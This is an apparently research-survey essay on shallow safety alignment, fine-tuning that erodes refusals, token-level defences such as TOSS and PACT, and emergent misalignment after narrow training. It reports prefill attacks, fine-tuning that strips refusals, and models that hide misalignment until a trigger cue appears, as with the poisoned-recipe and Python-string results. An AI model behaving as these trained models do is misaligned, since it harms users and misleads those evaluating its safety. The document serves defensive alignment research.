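Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that gradients are weaker at later token positions. A late token depends on a longer context, which they say dilutes its gradient as it passes through the attention layers. An early token also affects every later prediction, so computations at early positions receive gradients from more loss terms than those at late positions. On their account, safety training stops before it has finished changing the model's behavior at later positions.

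The argument is informal, and it is unclear why the late predictions should learn less. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so gradients that arrive through the early positions also update the weights that the late positions use.

Bach and colleagues look for unfinished positions by finding "base-favored" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. They counted about 45 at the start of harmful answers and 35 later on, compared with 30 and 25 in ordinary answers. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. However, each model's probabilities sum to 1, so any difference between the models produces some base-favored tokens, whether or not training was incomplete. They also compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the base model of the next version, Llama-3.1-8B, which adds differences unrelated to safety training.

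The remedy penalizes the logits of the 100 most base-favored tokens in harmful answers. It also trains the model to imitate a teacher whose logits are 1.2 times the chat model's minus 0.2 times the base model's. In tests where the answer began with harmful text, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. MMLU scores changed by less than one point. The teacher pushes the model away from the base model at every position, so the improvement doesn't show that the penalized tokens caused the problem.

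Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, instead attribute the pattern to how predictable the later tokens are. After "I cannot fulfill", the base model already assigns high probability to the rest of a refusal, so there is little left to learn. They call this tendency to continue a response as it began autoregressive consistency. They formally assume that for any ε above zero there is a position after which the base model gives every observed token a probability above 1 − ε.

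The first step of the proof bounds how much the predicted probabilities can respond to the logits. The matrix of derivatives is A = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of probabilities. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, so

sum of squared entries of A ≤ tr(A) = 1 − Σₖ pₖ² < 2ε

If C bounds how fast the logits change with the parameters, the probabilities change by at most C√(2ε) per unit of distance the parameters move. Late predictions therefore change slowly and contribute only a small share of the gradient. The main theorem extends this result to many steps of supervised fine-tuning or DPO. If the derivatives at late positions and the loss gradient are bounded, a small enough learning rate keeps the change in late predictions within a chosen limit.

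For a limit of 0.01, that last condition keeps the run so short that no late logit can move by more than about 0.14. If the early logits are no more sensitive to the parameters than the late ones, they can't move farther either, and the run is too short to turn a compliant opening into a refusal. So the theorem explains shallow alignment only if the early logits are much more sensitive than the late ones.

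The assumption holds only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the observed token rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off at around 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the bound √(2ε) is 1, which rules out nothing. They argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary language because many wordings can mean the same thing. The expected gradient could then be small. For example, if half the refusals continue one way and half another, and the model gives each wording a probability of 0.5, the individual gradients cancel on average.

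The two explanations differ on how strong the gradient should be for a late token that the base model does not expect, such as the start of a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer. It should be weak if distance from the start matters, and strong if predictability does. Qi and colleagues had already trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on such examples, with refusals that began after as many as 100 harmful tokens. When an answer started with 40 harmful tokens, this training reduced harmful continuations from 57.0% to 4.5%. This favors predictability, though a direct test would compare gradients for equally likely tokens at different positions. On the same model, Bach and colleagues found almost no difference between training on these examples (0.8% harmful continuations) and their own remedy (0.5%).

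### Why harmless fine-tuning erodes refusals

If refusals depend on a few openings, harmless training data could weaken them simply by making other openings more likely. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, developed a theory of when this happens. At a given position, let q be the probability that the model's answer will turn out safe. Let a⁺ be the distribution of the next token among safe answers, and a⁻ the distribution among unsafe ones. A small change Δz in the logits then changes the probability of a safe answer by approximately

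q(1 − q) · (a⁺ − a⁻) · Δz

Huang and colleagues split the effect of supervised training into a driving force, the pull toward the training text, and a rebound force, the push away from the model's own prediction. The kernel carries both to other contexts. In the simplest case, where the kernel is the identity and safe and unsafe answers share no tokens at this position, the rebound force is

−q Σₖ(a⁺ₖ)² + (1 − q) Σₖ(a⁻ₖ)²

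Suppose 90% of answers are safe and unsafe answers have ten equally likely openings. If every refusal starts with the same token, the rebound force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If refusals also have ten equally likely openings, it is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. The force is about eleven times as strong when refusals all start the same way. On harmless prompts, it depends on the model's predictions, so it should be strongest in a model that has learned to refuse too much.

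Huang and colleagues tested this prediction by training Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to refuse, using four sets of safe answers that ranged from one fixed template to varied styles. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca. At equal levels of safety, models trained on more uniform refusals lost those refusals faster. The same happened when the fine-tuning data was harmful.

The experiment supports the advice to vary the wording of refusals, but it doesn't isolate the rebound force. Alpaca answers begin by doing what the user asked, as harmful answers do, so training on them may directly increase compliance. The driving force may therefore not be small, even though Huang and colleagues treat Alpaca as unrelated to safety. All the models had also trained on Alpaca before they learned to refuse, and Huang and colleagues found in a separate experiment that models adapt faster to data they have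 seen before. This could have accelerated the loss of refusals here. Both problems apply to uniform and varied refusals alike, so neither explains the difference between them.

They did not measure the two forces, which involve quantities too large to compute for these models. The theory also assumes that the kernel stays fairly stable during training, so it leaves out the changes that the curvature objection depends on.

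The factor q(1 − q) in the formula gives another reason why early tokens matter. Once the opening has settled whether an answer will be safe, q is close to 0 or 1, so this factor is small and small changes to later predictions have little effect on the outcome. Huang and colleagues point to the higher probability of short prefixes, but this cannot favor early positions overall because the probabilities of all prefixes of a given length sum to 1.

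### Dropping risky tokens with TOSS

In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried masking the first five tokens of every answer. This made the model safer than ordinary fine-tuning did, but worse at the task. Predictions for some later tokens, including words with no harmful meaning, had also drifted toward those of an unsafe model.

Their method, TOSS, selects tokens by content instead of position. It fine-tunes one copy of the chat model on harmful answers and another on useful ones, and gives each token in the training data the score

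log(p_harmful / p_useful)

where the two probabilities come from the two copies. This has the form of excess loss, with the harmful copy as the reference model. TOSS ranks all the tokens together and masks the top 10%.

The training data combined 90,000 ordinary examples with 22,000 harmful ones. A language model compared each method's answers with those of a model trained on all the data, so a score of 50% means no difference. SEAL, an earlier method, drops whole examples.

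| Method | Llama-3-8B: safety | Llama-3-8B: task | Llama-2-7B: safety | Llama-2-7B: task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% of tokens | 65.0 | 48.0 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| SEAL | 68.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 52.5 |
| TOSS | 87.5 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 57.3 |
| TOSS, refined over two rounds | 93.8 | 68.9 | 74.4 | 60.7 |

Both copies contributed, since using only the harmful copy improved safety but reduced task performance, and using only the useful copy did not improve safety. Using the same score to drop whole examples also worked less well.

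However, the comparison with example-level methods may be unfair. About 20% of the examples were harmful, and every method discarded 10% of its examples or tokens, so example-level methods could remove at most about half of the harmful examples. Masking 10% of the tokens can cover more of the harmful examples if harmful answers are shorter than average. Li and colleagues also report only win rates, which do not measure how often the TOSS model still complied with harmful requests. Random masking raised the safety win rate to 65.0% on one model and had no such effect on the other, so a modest gain on a single model is weak evidence that a selection rule works.

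### Constraining 50 safety tokens

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage*'s PACT method keeps all the training tokens and instead constrains some of the model's predictions. To choose which predictions to constrain, the researchers compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model on the chat model's own answers to harmful questions. They averaged the change in each vocabulary token's probability from the base model to the chat model over all positions, and kept the 50 tokens with the largest increase. The top ten included "I", "cannot", "but", "assistant" and a comma.

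The base model gave harmful answers to 33.5% of harmful prompts. Adding 5 to the logits of the 50 selected safety tokens lowered this rate to 0.5%, while doing the same for 50 random tokens produced a rate of 35.0%. Blocking the safety tokens raised the rate only from 33.5% to 41.5%. The safety tokens can trigger a refusal, but the base model didn't depend on them for most of its safe answers.

During fine-tuning, PACT adds a KL penalty restricted to these tokens. The penalty uses the original model's probabilities, multiplied by each token's importance and rescaled to sum to 1 within the set. If the fine-tuned model's probabilities are rescaled too, the penalty constrains only how likely the tokens are relative to one another. In that case, "I" and "cannot" could both become ten times less likely without changing the penalty.

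The reference signal can also be unreliable on harmful training examples because the original model, given an answer that already complies, may itself stop predicting a refusal. PACT therefore mixes in the original model's logits for the same answer without the user's prompt, especially at early positions.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The harm columns give the percentage of harmful responses on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Safe LoRA and AsFT restrict the direction of parameter updates.

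| Method | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: harm | News topics: accuracy | News topics: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56.6 | 7.0 | 83.2 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.7 | 94.5 | 89.9 | 95.0 |
| Per-position constraint | 56.0 | 80.0 | 89.3 | 45.5 |
| Safe LoRA | 73.7 | 44.5 | 91.1 | 95.0 |
| AsFT | 80.5 | 48.0 | 89.1 | 70.5 |
| PACT | 80.9 | 29.5 | 89.1 | 13.5 |

Qi and colleagues' constraint did far worse here than in their own experiments. In one mathematics run, the model learned nothing and still lost most of its refusals. The constraint did better in other runs. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised mathematics accuracy slightly above ordinary fine-tuning, but the rate of harmful responses was still 78.5%. The values of β that worked for two older models may not suit newer ones.

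In an ablation of PACT on the news task, a KL penalty on the entire vocabulary left harmful responses at 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered the rate to 69.0%, and weighting those tokens by importance lowered it to 51.5%. Adding the reference without the prompt then cut it to 10.5%, which accounts for most of the improvement. When the news data contained no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning raised harmful responses only from 7% to 8%, so this task provides little evidence about how harmless data erodes safety.

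### A control matched for frequency

Random tokens are a fair control only if they are otherwise similar to the selected ones. Fifty tokens drawn at random from a large vocabulary will mostly be rare, whereas PACT's list includes some of the most common tokens in English.

In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) used a stricter control in an experiment on training order. Training on source A and then B gives a slightly different model from training on B and then A. Sweeney predicted how much each vocabulary token contributes to the resulting difference in loss on new text, and called the ten tokens that widened it most "harmful", a label unrelated to dangerous content. Sweeney then cut the loss weights on those tokens by 90% during training while keeping the average weight constant.

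For Qwen-3-4B, downweighting the selected tokens closed a median of 32.0% of the gap over 90 trials. Downweighting other, equally frequent tokens closed 0.2%. The gap shrank in 68 of 90 trials with the selected tokens and in 45 of 90 with the controls. Neither a change in the average weight nor the frequency of the tokens can account for the difference.

However, Sweeney chose the control tokens from those with predicted contributions near zero rather than at random, so the experiment compares the top of the ranking with its middle. It also used very short runs of plain gradient descent and did not test refusals. TOSS and PACT would benefit from the same kind of control, with masks or penalties applied to tokens matched for frequency and also for position, since refusals are concentrated at the start of a response.

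### Harm that begins late in an answer

Protecting the first few tokens is enough only if an answer that starts safely stays safe. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and letting the model continue. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat. One was trained further on ordinary refusals, one learned to refuse after a harmful opening, and one learned to return to a refusal after harmful text at any point. They trained the third version on whichever of 32 random positions made a harmful continuation most likely. The table shows the percentage of harmful continuations for passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

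| Additional training | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 | At a random point, 25 | At a random point, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Recovery from a harmful opening | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Recovery at any point | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

With only ordinary refusal training, a safe beginning gave no protection. Training to recover from a harmful opening also helped with later passages, but much less than training for those passages directly. The pattern was similar for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it, although Gemma handled harmful openings worse after training for later passages than after training for the openings themselves.

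These results show a limit to what any weighting by position can achieve. Qi and colleagues' loss only weakly constrains tokens from the sixth onward, so it would do little to stop fine-tuning from weakening a model's ability to recover later in an answer. However, Lyu and colleagues inserted the harmful text themselves, and a model that has begun to refuse may rarely produce such text on its own. For ordinary requests, the opening of the answer could still determine most outcomes.

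Safety training need not be shallow. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and their predictions stay far from the base model's throughout the output on safety data but close to it on general data. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request and make a decision before it replies, and also finds a lasting difference from the base model. But when the experimenters overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match. A short stretch of text can therefore still control the outcome even when the model diverges greatly from the base model at late positions.

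## Why narrow training changes behavior broadly

Training on selected tokens limits unwanted changes to a model's behavior only if a narrow training signal has a narrow effect. In experiments where all the training data concerned a single task, the effect was often broad.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. They named this spread emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of harmful answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

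The broader misalignment largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The target tokens were nearly identical, so a token's text does not determine how far its effect spreads. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 trained on this version still gave misaligned answers when a question included cues from the training prompts.

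In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 training sets and counted only harmful behavior outside the subject of the training data. For 12 of the sets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no broad misalignment, so it came from the harmful answers rather than from fine-tuning on that subject.

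Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that training on bad advice shifts the model toward a general type of author who would write it. Another is that the updates for the narrow task happen to change parameters that also affect other behavior.

### Narrow and general solutions

A model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere. Soligo, Turner and colleagues achieved this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) by adding a KL penalty on text from other domains. Without the penalty, the model learned a general solution and gave harmful answers on other subjects too.

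*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of the general and narrow solutions by efficiency, meaning how large a parameter change each one needs, and by stability. The general solution needed a smaller change and was more stable. With the narrow solution, misalignment spread after only a little further training without the penalty.

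A two-parameter model shows how narrow training can change behavior broadly. Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-odds of a harmful answer by 2a + b on medical questions and by 2a on all others. Both parameters start at zero, and the training data contains only harmful medical answers. The gradient of the medical log-odds is 2 for a and 1 for b, so a grows twice as fast as b. The table compares two ways to raise the medical log-odds by 5.

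| Solution | a | b | Length of parameter change | Rise on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 4 |
| Narrow | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Gradient descent finds the general solution, although a narrow one fits the training data equally well. A strong KL penalty on other questions keeps the general parameter a near zero and leaves the narrow parameter b free. If the trainer then drops the penalty and the medical log-odds rise by another 2.5, a reaches 1 and the log-odds on other questions rise by 2.

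Weighting the loss on the medical tokens would change only the speed of training. The outcome depends on the factor of 2, which represents a general tendency that is easier to change than a purely medical one. With a factor of 0.1, ordinary training would find an almost perfectly narrow solution without any penalty.

### Seven methods for selective generalization

*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways to train a model on narrow data without unwanted changes to the model's other behavior. One test trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, with about 300 helpful, harmless answers as alignment data. The aim was a model that gave harmful advice only about medicine.

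The other test trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, always a correct one, and the assistant confirmed it. The model also learned to confirm false claims about mathematics, capital cities and medicine, even when it could give the right answer. In the alignment data for this test, the assistant corrected false claims about capitals.

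| Method | What it constrains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed training | Probability of the answers in the alignment data | Prevented the medical spread only with extra weight, at a cost to the task |
| KL penalty | All output probabilities on the alignment data | Among the best two on medicine, promising on false claims |
| Representation constraint | Internal activations on the alignment data | Promising on false claims |
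| Gradient projection | Task updates along the alignment gradient | Best trade-off on false claims |
| Safe LoRA | Updates outside the difference between base and chat model | Poor in both tests |
| DPO | Preference for aligned over misaligned answers | Among the best two on medicine |
| O-LoRA | Overlap between two sets of added parameters | Poor |

The results on false claims varied widely over six runs per method, so the ranking of the methods there is uncertain. The results on medicine varied little between runs, but every method still traded some task performance for general alignment.

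Extra weight and a KL penalty constrain different things, even on the same text. Suppose the original model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible continuations, and the alignment example contains the first.

| Predicted probabilities | Ordinary loss | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Drifted: 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Memorized: 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.01 | 1.23 |

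The ordinary loss doesn't change when the third continuation becomes three times as likely, and it is lowest when the model has memorized the example. The KL penalty rises in both cases. A model can easily memorize 300 answers, and after that their weight hardly matters, as is true for any contexts the model can tell apart. Until then, a large weight pulls the model toward the wording of those answers, which can compete with the task. The KL penalty pulls only against drift.

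A reader suggested in a comment on Azarbal and colleagues' post that the two methods should be almost equivalent if the original model wrote the answers. This is true on average, because the ordinary gradient, p − o, averaged over tokens drawn from the original distribution q, is p − q, the gradient of the KL penalty. But a small data set contains one fixed answer per prompt, so repeated passes do not average out the randomness in that answer. The KL penalty avoids this noise by using the whole distribution.

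The alignment data also has to be close to the behavior at risk. Only corrections about greatest common divisors stopped the model from confirming false claims about them. In a simpler experiment, Azarbal and colleagues taught a model to assign colors to points according to a trigger word, then reversed the colors for words such as "happy". Accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. Examples from one other category could restore accuracy in several more, but accuracy was hardest to restore for words for negative emotions, probably because they are closely related to the changed words. This fits the idea that interference depends on how much contexts overlap.

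### Choosing the text to constrain

Kaczér and colleagues applied their KL penalty to the harmful training data, so it opposed both the narrow change and its spread to other topics. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general questions and on new questions from the training domain. A narrow solution would have a low percentage on general questions and a high one in the training domain.

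| Training data | Ordinary training | With KL penalty | With selected benign data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Security advice | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

In a separate test with redefined arithmetic operators, the KL penalty kept accuracy at 0% or 1%, compared with 30% to 38% under ordinary training. The penalty did not hurt performance on questions in Faroese, a language in which the model had little ability, so its effect depends on the task.

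The last column adds a small amount of benign data, equal to 5% of the training set. To choose it, Kaczér and colleagues scored each candidate example by

(average loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / (loss under the aligned model + ε)

where ε is a small constant. This resembles the excess loss used to find useful pretraining tokens, except that it selects whole examples for what they protect. None of the misaligned models had trained on the data set in question. The score favored refusals, which made the model's general answers less coherent, so the final version excluded them. These results come from single runs.

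Adding benign data can also hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With up to 90% insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When a system prompt told them to format their answers as Python strings, the rate rose to 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the one trained on 90%. Coding cues could also trigger misaligned behavior in models trained on 10,000 benign examples after the insecure code.

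GPT-4o showed the same pattern after training on a set of recipes in which 20% were for fish and contained poison. It learned to give misaligned answers on related subjects, doing so in 8.7% of replies to a user who was bored on a fishing trip but never when the user was bored on a road trip. The model had evidently learned from the benign data when to misbehave. Its misalignment was narrower than ordinary emergent misalignment, but still extended well beyond recipes.

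### Shared tokens and activations

Chat models wrap every message, whatever its subject, in the same template tokens, such as a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Work from 2026 on token-regularized fine-tuning attributes the spread of trained behavior to unrelated topics to these shared tokens, and the method reduced off-topic generalization by an average of 54.3%. Giving all prompt tokens zero weight in the loss, as Domingues and colleagues did, does not prevent this spread, because gradients from the answer tokens still pass through the model's activations at the template positions.

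In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's activations on each test prompt overlapped with those on the training prompts before narrow fine-tuning. When the overlap was greater, fine-tuning shifted the two sets of activations in more similar ways. In a middle layer, the overlap explained 84% of the variation in this similarity at the last prompt token, compared with 25% when they averaged over all prompt tokens. Overlap with random directions explained less than 10%.

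Nadaf tested whether shared activations cause narrow training to change behavior in other domains. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same responses after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless or cautious. The differences in activations between the two descriptions defined a small "persona" subspace, which was similar across four unrelated domains before any harmful training.

Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding this subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results are good evidence that the model already had a general tendency that narrow training could strengthen. However, removing the subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior.

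Applying the same projection to the weight gradient had almost no effect (26.6% against 26.7%), perhaps because updates outside the protected directions can still produce activations inside them. Azarbal and colleagues, however, got a good trade-off on false claims with gradient projection, using directions computed from alignment data.

Nadaf's measurements also suggest that the first gradient poorly predicts which data will cause misalignment. A first step on insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers, relative to aligned ones, about 7% more than a step on the same code with an educational framing. But gradients from benign conversations pointed slightly more toward misaligned answers than gradients from insecure code did.

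### Unlearning refusals in one domain

Narrow training can change behavior broadly even when the training data contains no harmful answers. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) used NPO to suppress a model's own refusals on one subject, as a trainer might want to do for a security tool that has to discuss attacks. The forget set contained only refusals, so the models saw no examples of harmful compliance.

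The table shows refusal rates, in percent, when the target was general safety. The "retain" columns show the rates when ordinary training on refusals from the other domains and on benign instructions was added.

| Subject | Mistral 7B: before | Unlearned | With retain data | Qwen2.5 7B: before | Unlearned | With retain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
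| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 100 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

On Mistral, cybersecurity refusals fell further than refusals on the target subject. MMLU accuracy dropped by about one point or less in the unlearned models, so the damage would not have shown up in a test of general knowledge. Retain data restored cybersecurity refusals completely on Mistral but only partly on Qwen, and left large gaps on bias in both models.

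Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had a more limited effect. Refusals of safety requests fell from 94% to 64% on Mistral and from 98% to 91% on Qwen, and most other subjects changed little. The loss of refusals followed the similarity between the requests' activations before training. Cybersecurity requests mainly resembled safety requests, while safety requests resembled all the other groups.

Refusals on different subjects tend to start with the same few words, which probably makes this spread hard to avoid. Lowering the probability of "I cannot" after one kind of harmful request is likely to lower it after others. Consistent with this, as Qwen's training continued, its predictions for the first token of the answer moved further from the original model's on the untargeted subjects too.

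Mushtaq and colleagues call the result emergent misalignment, but they measured only whether the models refused. The insecure-code models volunteered harmful advice in response to innocent questions, and a model that refuses fewer harmful requests does not necessarily do that.

### Learning rates and early stopping

If a narrow solution exists, different optimizer settings might lead to it without a penalty. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues looked for such settings by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules. They varied the length of the warm-up and used learning rates that declined smoothly, restarted, or rose and fell in cycles.

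Runs that fit the harmful data better were generally less aligned, with a correlation of 0.84 between training loss and alignment on a set of 320 questions. In some pairs of runs, the one with the lower training loss was better aligned, but the largest such gap in alignment on this set was only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. On the 24 questions most often used for emergent misalignment, the largest gap was 16 points, probably because there were so few questions.

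None of the schedules found a narrow solution. The experiment covered one model and one data set, with LoRA only, so it does not rule out a schedule that would work. Still, every schedule minimized the same loss, which did not favor the narrow solution.

Stopping training early can sometimes avoid misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with the same models trained on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their runs. Across all the models, seven runs led to misalignment. In five of these, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no statistically significant misalignment. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task after 8 of 40 steps, just before its alignment began to deteriorate.

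GPT-4o's fine-tuning service did not provide checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein reduced its learning rate to 3% of the default. The model's misalignment fell by 76.5%, and it kept 97.7% of its task performance.

Both results could mean that the models trained less rather than that they reached a different solution. A model can write insecure code reliably while its loss on the training examples is still falling, and stopping at that point avoids the later updates. Stopping early is useful when the task needs only a small change, but it did not work for reckless medical advice. Training on that advice made all 12 models misaligned, after only 39% of task progress on average, and no checkpoint combined 90% of the task with unimpaired alignment. Part of this difference comes from the test, whose questions about harm and human safety overlapped with the medical training.

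### Answer length and other surface features

Some reported effects may come from superficial properties of the data, such as answer length. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to restore alignment, and the second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the answers were similar in length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model became misaligned again during the second round of bad advice.

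This is a serious problem for claims that a few examples can permanently repair a misaligned model. It is much weaker evidence against the original effect, because narrow training still produced broad misalignment, even after Rao and colleagues matched the lengths. Nadaf also held the code tokens constant when comparing insecure and educational code, so length cannot explain the difference between their first gradients. But that difference was small, and after 375 steps the model trained on insecure code was no more misaligned than the one trained on educational code.

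The controls used by Domingues and colleagues had the same prompts as the harmful data, but their answers may have differed in length. Harmless data also does not always give such clean results. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, even the highest-rated answers caused some misalignment, though less than the lowest-rated ones. Comparing a harmful data set with a matched harmless one therefore estimates the spread better than comparing the model before and after training.

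Measured misalignment also depends on the test prompts. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examined why studies disagree about whether adding benign data prevents misalignment from spreading. No single property of the added data explained the disagreement, but lengthening the test prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment in the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* finds more misalignment when training and test prompts have a similar functional structure. A method that passes the usual short questions may therefore fail on longer prompts or on prompts that resemble the training data.
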